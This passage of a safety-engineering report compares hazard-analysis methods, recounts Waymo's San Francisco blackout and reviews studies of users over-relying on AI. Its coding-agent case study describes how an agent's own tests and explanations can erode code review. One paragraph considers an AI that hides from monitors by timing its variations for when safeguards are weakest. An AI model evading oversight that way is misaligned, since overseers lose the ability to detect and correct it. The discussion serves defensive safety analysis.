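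FRAM adds the least to finding this pattern. Any competent procedure for managing changes would include checking whether the safeguards still suit the new model, and a RIPSHA team studying transient operations would probably check this too. The FRAM diagram is still useful because it lists the activities that depend on the agent's behaviour, all of which need rechecking.

The third pattern is a loop in which the agent writes code, a developer submits it, a reviewer accepts it, and the agent then reads it as background for its next task. Over months, the tests, documentation and examples that people use to tell normal code from abnormal code increasingly reflect the agent's judgements. Suppose the agent tends to write payment software that retries a failed charge without limit. If it also writes the tests, it may write them on the assumption that unlimited retries are correct. The tests will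 then fail when a developer adds a limit, and the developer may remove the limit.

A reviewer looking at any single change would not catch this, because each change agrees with the code around it. The company could damp the loop by having people write the tests for the most important behaviour, or by keeping a set of older tests that the agent cannot alter. Either measure takes time, and staff under pressure would be tempted to let the agent maintain those tests as well.

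The fourth pattern concerns the explanation the agent attaches to its code. The reviewer usually reads it before or alongside the code, and so checks whether the code does what the agent intended instead of working out what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. If so, hiring more reviewers would help with the drift in review times but would not solve this problem.

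The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it on actual reviewers. A company could do so by planting known flaws in some changes and withholding the agent's explanation from half of the reviewers. Reviewers without the explanation might not do better, since it can also help them notice when the code does something the agent never mentioned. As a compromise, reviewers could write a sentence on what the code does before they see the explanation.

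Carlucci and colleagues also report two patterns that they discarded. One, about information leaking as a side effect of ordinary work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other was ordinary software quality management. Reporting these is good practice because it shows that the method can produce suggestions that analysts reject on closer examination.

### What STPA and STECA found in the same company

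Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA, which searches for unsafe commands, and system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) to the same imaginary company. Analysts use STECA to find gaps in a system that exists only as a written description. Published safety frameworks are such descriptions, so they combined several into one document and modelled who controls what.

The STECA model, with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, revealed about 50 points where the public description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four responsibilities had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting the model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The documents described mechanisms for enforcing rules but not who kept the rules up to date. They named someone who could widen the use of a model before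 a full audit, but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such people and not have mentioned them.

FRAM was unlikely to reveal these gaps because the analysts included a function called "set and maintain policies" in the model, and so assumed that someone performed it.

In the STPA, the analysts identified six losses and eight hazards, and generated about 250 loss scenarios, which they grouped into 35 general types. They emphasised that the command to stop the agent could arrive after the harmful output had spread. The safety team might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. The FRAM analysis included late monitoring, but only for the decision to accept code, and it had no function for stopping the agent.

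The STPA scenarios from Carlucci and colleagues also include adaptations, although they present FRAM as the method that reveals gradual weakening. In these scenarios, one controller stops checking because past performance was good, one gets used to warnings that prove harmless, and one overreacts to an earlier incident. In another, a false alarm damages trust between teams, so people are slower to act on the next alarm. Each of the four FRAM patterns also corresponds to at least one hazard on the STPA list, which already included, for example, safeguards that do not match the model's abilities and evaluation criteria that the evaluated system has influenced.

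FRAM's distinct contribution was to show how separate changes could be connected. An STPA table could list overtrusting reviewers in one row and outdated monitoring in another without showing that the same pressure causes both. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran the three in parallel. The order makes sense because studying how a safeguard drifts is of little use until the analyst knows whether anyone is responsible for it.

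The comparison is weak evidence about how the methods would perform for other teams. The same small team applied all three to one case and, while using each method, knew what the others were producing. The team also used language models to suggest couplings, patterns and scenarios, then reviewed the suggestions. Its work was therefore open to the anchoring described in the fourth pattern, and the team advises readers to treat the results as candidates.

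### Three limits of the coding-agent study

FRAM depends on work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled work-as-imagined. They could not observe whether developers approve actions without reading them or whether reviewers skim explanations. They also could not find undocumented habits that prevent important failures, like the Amsterdam handover. Reviewers at a real company may, for example, ask a colleague to look at anything that involves passwords. The four patterns are reasonable predictions from how the functions depend on each other, and the companies hold the records that could confirm or refute them.

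The method also assumes that technology varies little. This is reasonable for a pump or a conventional computer program. But a coding agent can give different answers to the same request, and the quality of its work depends heavily on context, as a person's does. Yet it works far faster than a person and faces none of the social pressures that keep people careful. Carlucci and colleagues overrode the assumption and described the agent's variability as they would a person's. They think FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor conventionally technological. Until someone develops one, analysts will probably make this adjustment in different ways.

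Finally, FRAM assumes that everyone and everything in the system is trying to do its job under imperfect conditions. An AI system that adjusted its behaviour to avoid detection would violate this assumption. It could time its variations for when the safeguards were weakest, so they would no longer combine by accident. None of the four patterns requires such intent. STPA handles deception better because an analyst can list false information as a cause of an unsafe command without deciding whether anyone meant to deceive. FRAM can therefore be only part of the analysis for a company that worries about deception by its models.

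### Adding numbers with Bayesian networks

A FRAM diagram shows which functions affect each other but not how strongly. Patriarca warns that analysts cannot work through the couplings of a large system by hand. Mohsendokht, Li and colleagues combined FRAM with a Bayesian network in *Systemic risk analysis of complex socio-technical systems from the safety-II perspective* (January 2026) and applied the combination to a seaport, from a ship's arrival to the storage of its containers.

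A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the variables that point to it. In the seaport model, the variables include the outputs of nine main functions, such as operating the quay crane, and four background functions. Each output has one of four states, depending on its timing and precision.

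| | Early | On time | Delayed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Stable | Stable | Low variability | High variability |
| Satisfactory | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Inaccurate | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Faulty | High | High | High | High |

Mohsendokht and colleagues used the port's historical records to calculate that the quay crane had a 68.8% chance of stable output, 22.7% of low variability, 6.7% of moderate and 1.8% of high. For mooring ships, they had several years of data. No such records exist for the crane operator's performance, so three experienced experts gave percentages for conditions such as training, time pressure and fatigue on a typical busy day. The analysts combined these mathematically and got a 0.5% chance of stable performance, 53.6% of low variability, 45.9% of moderate and none of high. Published research and a panel of experts supplied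 the list of factors that affect each kind of function.

To compare functions, Mohsendokht and colleagues score the four states from 1 (stable) to 4 (high) and take the average. The figures above give about 1.4 for the crane and 2.5 for its operator. This suggests that the port should look at the operator's working conditions first, although the crane's score comes from equipment records and the operator's from three people's opinions. Data on organisations is even harder to get, because managers are often reluctant to criticise their own management.

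The network also needs a rule for combining influences on the same output. Mohsendokht and colleagues use one called noisy-MAX, in which each influence acts separately and the output is as bad as the worst effect of any of them. For any level of variability c:

P(output no worse than c) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here P₁ is the probability that the output would be no worse than c under the first influence alone, and so on for the others. If a review has a 90% chance of at most low variability with a staff shortage alone, and an 80% chance with a misleading explanation alone, it has a 72% chance with both.

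The rule greatly reduces the number of probabilities that analysts have to estimate, but it makes FRAM much less useful because it excludes harm from combinations of individually harmless variations, which is what FRAM analysts are looking for. If neither the shortage nor the explanation could produce a highly variable review alone, the rule gives no chance that they will do so together. Analysts could fill in the full table of probabilities for the few combinations that worry them most and keep the rule for the rest.

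The coding agent would also be difficult to model with an ordinary Bayesian network, because the arrows in such a network cannot form a loop. This restriction causes no trouble in a model where containers move from ship to yard, but the agent reads code that it wrote earlier, and the third of the four patterns depends on this loop. Analysts would need a dynamic network, which repeats the variables for each month, and would have to estimate how much each month's code influences the next.

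The four states can also hide an adaptation. A reviewer who accepts good code on time gets a "stable" rating whether the review took 30 minutes or 3. The rating changes only when flawed code gets through, and by then the safety margin is gone. An AI company using this approach would do better to model the thoroughness of the review as a separate output and estimate its probabilities by planting flaws in code under review.

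Mohsendokht and colleagues validated the network mainly with sensitivity analysis, checking that small changes in the inputs produced sensible changes in the results. This can expose mistakes in how the model was built, but it does not show that delays and accidents at the port occur as often as the model implies.

### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel calls the thinking behind FRAM Safety-II and contrasts it with a conventional approach, Safety-I. In his comparison, people who practise Safety-I try to have as few things as possible go wrong, respond after something has happened, and see human beings mainly as a liability. Those who practise Safety-II try to have as many things as possible go right, see people as the source of a system's flexibility, and treat variation in their work as inevitable and often useful.

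Part of Hollnagel's case is that accidents are rare, which leaves people little to learn from. Another part is that engineers can analyse technical parts and design fairly precise defences against their failure, but cannot do the same for people, and still less for organisations. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel accepts that Safety-I has greatly reduced risk and regards it as complementary to Safety-II. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, describes a similar contrast between managing safety through centralised control and managing it through guided adaptability.

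Leveson rejects the contrast itself, arguing in a 2020 paper that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. They act before accidents happen, just as hospitals sterilise their instruments before infections occur. Leveson is clearly right on this point, because fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP are all ways to look for problems in advance, and Hollnagel's description of Safety-I hardly accounts for them.

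Leveson also considers "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone, because output can rise while safety gets worse. In the coding company, more accepted submissions per reviewer would look like success, but this is also the first pattern of drift. A FRAM team can avoid this confusion by stating the harm it wants to prevent before it models the work, as an STPA team does. Carlucci and colleagues did this by taking the hazards from their STPA.

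Analysts can use FRAM before anything has gone wrong, as in the coding-agent study, so Leveson's further criticism that the Safety-II literature offers no way to anticipate accidents goes too far. She could more reasonably ask for evidence that such predictions come true. The hospital and coding-agent studies do not provide it, and McNab and colleagues' study ends with the design of an improvement, before anyone could measure its effect on patients.

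Hollnagel and Leveson disagree most sharply about investigations. Hollnagel recommends that an investigator first build an account of everyday successful work, then look for the variation that led to the accident. Leveson replies that everyone already knows why brakes usually stop a car, and that the investigator needs to know why they failed this time. That is a good answer for brakes, which engineers designed and tested, but a weaker one for code review, because nobody may know how reviewers usually work. Suppose a dangerous change gets through because the reviewer relied on the agent's explanation. If every reviewer does this every day, replacing that reviewer won't fix the problem. Leveson's own approach would also uncover this habit, since it requires the investigator to find out why an action made sense to the person who took it.

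An analyst would learn little about the remaining safety margin from a month of watching the clinic's nurses skim drafts, or from seven months of shrinking review times without an incident. Leveson, following the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, argues that people usually discover the boundary of safe work only by crossing it.

Leveson would therefore design the system to stay safe even when people's performance varies beyond the expected range. A FRAM analyst can check whether each function meets this standard. For the coding agent, the analyst would assume that a reviewer will one day accept a change without reading it. If the company can detect and reverse that change before it does harm, it can tolerate varying review times. Otherwise, it needs another safeguard that does not depend on the reviewer, however well the reviews have gone so far.

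## Disruptions across operating modes

A safeguard that depends on people can weaken over months, as when review times at a coding company shrink, or fail within an hour, when a disturbance gives people more work than they can do. A team can look for sudden failures by repeating its analysis for each operating mode. RIPSHA's three modes (design, normal operations and transient operations) fit poorly when an AI service runs for days with a fault, too much work or a different model. The table below therefore uses seven modes.

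| Mode | What changes for users and staff | What an analyst should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | There are few users, and staff watch them closely | Which safeguards work only because there are few cases? |
| Normal use | Habits settle, and people check less | What do people now rely on without checking? |
| Overload | Requests arrive faster than staff can handle them | What happens to a case while it waits, and who can reduce demand? |
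| Degraded use | The service runs with missing data, slow answers or a weaker backup model | Can users tell, and what should they do differently? |
| Outage | People do the work without the system, or stop | Who can still do it by hand, and how many cases can they handle? |
| Model replacement | The system makes different mistakes and has a different manner | Which habits, instructions and checks suited only the old model? |
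| Recovery | The system returns to a backlog and to incomplete records | Who decides that it is ready, and which emergency shortcuts must end? |

Overload and outage need separate rows because people respond to them differently. In an outage, everyone can see that the system has stopped, and staff turn to the backup plan. An overloaded system still works for some people some of the time, so managers may keep it running, hoping it will catch up.

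Degraded use can be even harder to notice. Suppose the clinic's main model fails and the supplier switches to a smaller one that makes more mistakes with doses. The drafts arrive as usual, so the nurses keep skimming them. The team should therefore find out, for each mode, how staff would know they had entered it.

One event can also put two organisations in different modes. A power cut is an outage for a city's traffic lights, but it may be an overload for a company whose cars are still running.

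### Saturation in Woods's theory

In 2018 Woods turned graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when surprised, into a general theory. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Designers often forget these assumptions, which sound banal, as Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) acknowledges. Woods derives ten "proto-theorems" from them, in three groups.

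One group is about managing the risk of saturation. Woods (2019) defines adaptive capacity as the potential to adjust to future events, so an organisation must have it before the event. A unit (a person, team or company) therefore needs to act before it is saturated. A fire commander who waits to call more crews until the need is certain has waited too long, because the fire grows while the crews travel. Commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve.

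Another group is about networks of units. No unit can have enough capacity for everything, so each depends on its neighbours to lend staff, take over work or reduce their own demands. But neighbours can also make matters worse by protecting themselves. For example, a clinic that falls behind with its messages might tell patients to ring the hospital, whose switchboard is already busy.

The remaining group covers constraints, including pressure to be efficient, which can lead managers to remove spare staff. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it.

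Reserves alone are not enough to handle a new kind of trouble. Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes operators who have to work out what is happening and change the system while it runs. An analyst can check whether anyone on duty has the authority and tools to do this.

The theory helps people ask good questions, but a manager could not use it to calculate how many people to keep in reserve. It is also hard to refute, since someone can describe almost any collapse afterwards as saturation. For countable resources, a simple queueing model gives more definite answers.

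### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, employs people who answer its cars' requests for advice but do not drive the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo wrote in a letter to a US senator that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026). The company plans staffing based on projected demand.

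On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that it should go. The timeline below draws on Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator and on *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services. The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

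| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin a series of calls to its hotline |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
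| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later one of them is still on hold |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
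| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of obstruction than at any other time that day |

The cars stopped because they were waiting for people. According to Waymo's filing, a car unsure about a dark signal waits until someone answers, and from about 5 pm the answers came too slowly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement from three days after the blackout, says the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked well in smaller outages, and even on the day of the blackout the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the safeguard had become a bottleneck, which normal use had not revealed.

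Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that fit the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

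Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, almost twice as many as were in the area. It is unclear how often police officers or firefighters had to move a car. Waymo knows of two cases, but the city documented at least four and thinks its records are incomplete because staff had more urgent things to do.

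The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One public transport vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes behind a Waymo car. Dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The emergency number received about 40% more calls than usual that day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

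At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and the answers, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. So the people best placed to report which car was blocking an ambulance could not get through during the surge.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Woods's three patterns of breakdown fit the evening well. Requests piled up faster than people could answer them. Each car's caution was reasonable on its own but helped block the streets for everyone, including other Waymo cars. The company was still using a procedure that suited a smaller fleet.

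### A queue of waiting cars

This kind of queue can form suddenly. Suppose a company has 600 cars and 20 people to answer their requests for help. Each answer takes one minute, so the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. A car that sends a request stays where it is until someone answers.

On an ordinary day, each moving car sends one request an hour. The staff receive slightly fewer than 600 requests an hour, or about 10 a minute. Each takes a minute to answer, so about 10 cars are stopped at any time and half of the staff are free.

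During a blackout, each moving car asks six times an hour. The staff cannot keep up, so the number of stopped cars, n, grows. Stopped cars make no new requests, however, and eventually the cars still moving make only as many requests as the staff can answer:

(600 − n) × 6 = 1,200

This gives n = 400. Demand per moving car has risen sixfold, but the number of stopped cars has risen fortyfold. Each car is stopped for an average of 20 minutes, including 19 minutes waiting for someone to become free.

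The staff reach their limit when each moving car makes just over two requests an hour. At three requests an hour, 200 cars are already stopped. The queue also grows quickly, at first by about 39 cars a minute. About 200 cars are stopped after seven minutes and 380 after half an hour. If a manager waits an hour to see whether things improve, nearly all the damage will be done before they make the decision.

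| Response at six requests an hour | Cars stopped in traffic | Cars moving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 |
| Double the staff to 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Park 400 cars off the road | About 20 | About 180 |
| Change the software so that cars ask only once an hour | About 10 | About 590 |

The company loses little by parking two-thirds of the fleet, because those cars were not carrying passengers. It would have to park them early, however, since a car already stuck at an intersection may be unable to reach a parking space.

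Waymo keeps its request rates confidential, so nobody outside the company can put the true figures into the equation. A real queue can also be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may then advise a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for help. Smith suspects that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests could add delays beyond those caused by a shortage of staff.

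### What changed after the blackout

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and send fewer requests. Reducing requests was the most effective response in the invented example, so it is a sensible priority. Both measures are specific to blackouts, though, and a flood or an earthquake could produce a surge of different requests.

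The company told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, begun to sort problems by urgency, and improved staffing for large incidents. It would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity. Supervisor Myrna Melgar concluded that the support was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disasters.

New state rules followed in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and that local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. Lawmakers had required a dedicated hotline in 2024, so these measures did not originate with the blackout.

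The rules also require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and whether several stopped at once. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles had known of such incidents only from social media and the news. However, the rules count a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. This would exclude more than 96% of the stops in the blackout, including any where a car blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove on. The state's Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and San Francisco cannot see them.

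The city had asked the commission to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in exercises with local agencies. In May 2026 the commission's staff requested more information about Waymo's procedures during disruptions, and in August they approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection outside the scope of the review because safe operation on public roads is the other department's responsibility. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers permits, airports and vehicle design but has no section on emergency plans.

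Two later events provide some evidence of how Waymo copes now. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some ran out of battery while idling and blocked the road for hours. Waiting had used up a second finite resource, battery charge, so cars that had only been delayed now needed a tow truck.

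In November, heavy rain flooded some streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that, according to the company, it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked an intersection and another broke down. The queue example supports reducing the fleet early, and the disruption was much milder than in the blackout. But the company could act early because the storm was forecast, and it would have no such warning of a substation fire.

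### Withdrawn and replaced models

A system can also become unavailable when nothing has broken. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, so deployers should expect that it could happen again.

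The documented effect on customers is a loss of access for 19 days. This differs from an ordinary outage because nobody can say when it will end. Staff at a service that depends on such a model can postpone work for an afternoon, but over several weeks they will probably switch to another model. They then face two replacements in quick succession, one when the substitute arrives and one when the original returns. If the sepsis ward from the earlier example switched models, its doctors would have to learn the substitute's typical errors and then stop looking for them.

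A second supplier would help only if the ward had tested that supplier's model in advance. The team should also ask whether the ward could work without any model for 19 days, which depends on whether doctors have kept up the necessary skills.

Replacement can cause harm even when the new model works as its designers intended. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play from its chatbots. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and that this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. A safety team could have good reasons for such a change and still need to plan for people's distress.

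Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Many protested, some because they missed the older model's manner, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

These reactions show that users may value something the developer does not measure. They don't show how many people suffered lasting harm, since those who protest are not a representative sample. An analyst can still use them to add questions to the model-replacement row: who depends on this model's manner, how much warning will they get, and can they keep the old version for a while?

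### Which disruptions an analysis would have raised

A fair assessment has to rely on what people knew before the blackout, because it is easy to write a row that reads "remote staff overloaded; cars block the streets" afterwards.

Officials and researchers knew quite a lot about these risks before the blackout. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority told the state that driverless cars were obstructing traffic for anything from minutes to hours. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for transport automation. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for plans for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

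A team that asked what happens to a car while it waits would therefore probably have identified the hazard, but might still have rated it low because the confirmations had worked in smaller outages. On the day, they worked for about five hours before the surge. Waymo's filing does not explain why the surge began when it did, and an outside team would have had little chance of predicting it.

For the other cases, the answer depends on how specific the prediction has to be. A team working through the outage row would surely have considered losing a supplier's model, but few would have guessed that export controls would cause the loss. This matters little if the backup plan is the same for any cause. The dead batteries in July were easier to foresee, because the blackout had already shown that cars could spend a long time waiting. Engineers might well have failed to foresee users' grief over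 a chatbot before the Replika episode, but they would have had less excuse afterwards.

Applying seven modes to a worksheet of 30 parameters gives 210 combinations, and a team that fills in most of them will be able to point to a correct prediction after almost any accident. A fair evaluation of the method would also count the rows whose predictions did not come true, and check whether the row that predicted the accident stood out enough for a manager to act on it.

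One way to make it stand out is to calculate what would cause failure instead of estimating how likely a particular disaster is. In the queue example, a team can find that the service fails at slightly more than two requests an hour, and then ask what could double the usual rate, without foreseeing a blackout or knowing that cars will make six requests an hour. Managers could act on the two-request threshold before anyone agrees on the most likely cause.

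Comparing the modes can also expose a gap. According to Waymo's letter of February 2026, a car that loses its connection to the remote staff can drive on and find a place to pull over. In the blackout, cars stayed where they were while they waited for delayed answers. At least on paper, then, the fallback for a complete loss of help was safer than the fallback for a delay. A team that compared the outage and overload rows could ask why a car that has waited two minutes should not also drive on and pull over, and engineers could test the answer before the next emergency.

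## How users adapt to AI systems

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well the clinics' doctors did without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined on days when the software was off.

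If the software caused this decline, an analyst still needs to know how. The doctors may have lost some of their skill through lack of practice, or they may have kept it but got into the habit of waiting for the software's marks. Retraining would help with lost skill but might do little about the habit. The table separates five changes that are easy to confuse, with examples from the imaginary clinic whose nurses check a language model's drafts.

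| Change | How it comes about | In the imaginary clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on output without checking | Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing | Nurse sends a draft after reading two lines |
| Losing skill | The user practises a task less often and gets worse at it | Nurse struggles to write a reply unaided |
| Shifting attention | The system does part of the task, so the user attends to something else | Nurse answers the telephone while drafts scroll past |
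| Satisfying a safeguard | The user learns what the safeguard measures and supplies only that | Nurse scrolls to the end of a draft because "send" appears only there |
| Compensating for known faults | The user learns where the system fails and takes more care there | Nurse recalculates every dose for patients with kidney failure |

Compensating can make the work safer. A shift of attention can too, if the new task matters more than the old one.

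### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The Polish figures come from 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, the date determined whether it was on, so the doctors could not choose which patients to examine without it. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The patients' age and sex differed slightly between the two periods, but adjusting for both hardly changed the result.

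The doctors were also much busier in the second period, doing 1,382 examinations in three months, including the ones with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier period. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics gave the free places to people on their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry would probably find fewer adenomas with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was largest in the two clinics with the highest initial rates, as expected if those rates were partly luck. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI.

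The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed the same, although they were too rare for a precise comparison. Three of the study's authors describe it as hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other study of medical AI with direct evidence of lost skill.

The software's measured benefit also depends on the baseline. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. An analyst who started measuring after the launch would compare this with the 22.4% found without it and conclude that the software had raised detection by about 3 points. Compared with the period before the launch, detection with AI was about 3 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the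 software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

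This result is only partly reassuring, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors may also never have relied on the software enough to lose skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it and some disliked its sound signal.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the software is removed. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed the software in half of a hospital's examination rooms for three years, so the doctors kept switching between working with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started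 with high detection rates improved.

The Japanese group suggests in *Reply to Henry and East* that these doctors may have learned from the software. They may also have improved through three more years of practice. The study did not randomise doctors or patients, and doctors found invasive cancer more often in the patients examined without AI (1.8% versus 0.7%), so the two patient groups may have differed in ways that matching did not remove.

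Together, the three studies make a large and permanent loss of skill over a few months look unlikely. The Polish doctors had built up their ability over an average of almost 28 years, and three months is a short time in which to lose it. A habit of waiting for the software's marks seems more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when similar software was on. To separate the two explanations, a clinic could turn the software off for several weeks and measure detection each week. Detection should recover quickly if the cause is a habit, but would take practice to recover if doctors have lost skill.

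None of this establishes what happens to people who learn the job with AI. The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The difference between the first and last figures almost disappeared after adjustment for changes in their patients.

The same caution applies to reports of faster learning at work. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The researchers interpret this as faster learning, but the comparison measures the combined performance of agent and assistant.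 Testing the agents without the assistant would show how much they had learned.

### Reliance on wrong advice

Researchers can study reliance in controlled experiments by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from an AI system. Trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% when it was wrong. When the AI wrongly downgraded a finding, experts were as likely as trainees to follow it.

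A hospital also needs to know how doctors would have done without advice. In a randomised experiment in the same review, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points from their baseline without advice, and explanations of the predictions did not prevent the harm. The two effects differ greatly in size partly because they come from different comparisons, so neither is a safe estimate for another task.

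People follow wrong advice from other people as well as from machines. In an experiment by Gaube and others, which Liu and colleagues summarise, physicians interpreting chest X-rays did worse with inaccurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what looks like trust in AI may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

Interface design can reduce overreliance on AI. Buçinca and others (summarised by Liu and colleagues) tested designs that made 199 participants think harder about an AI's recommendations, and found less overreliance than with simple explanations. The participants rated these designs less favourably. People may look for ways around a design they dislike, so the benefit found in the experiment may not last in a workplace.

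All four experiments compare conditions, not the same users at different times, so they show a bias that can be present at first use but cannot show adaptation. Suppose the clinic plants wrong doses in some drafts and finds after six months that the nurses miss 40% of them. To tell whether the nurses have adapted, the clinic also needs the rate from the first week. If they also missed 40% then, they have not changed, and the clinic should look at the design of the screen or the training. If they missed 10% at first, they have become less careful, and if they missed 70%, they have learned to distrust the model.

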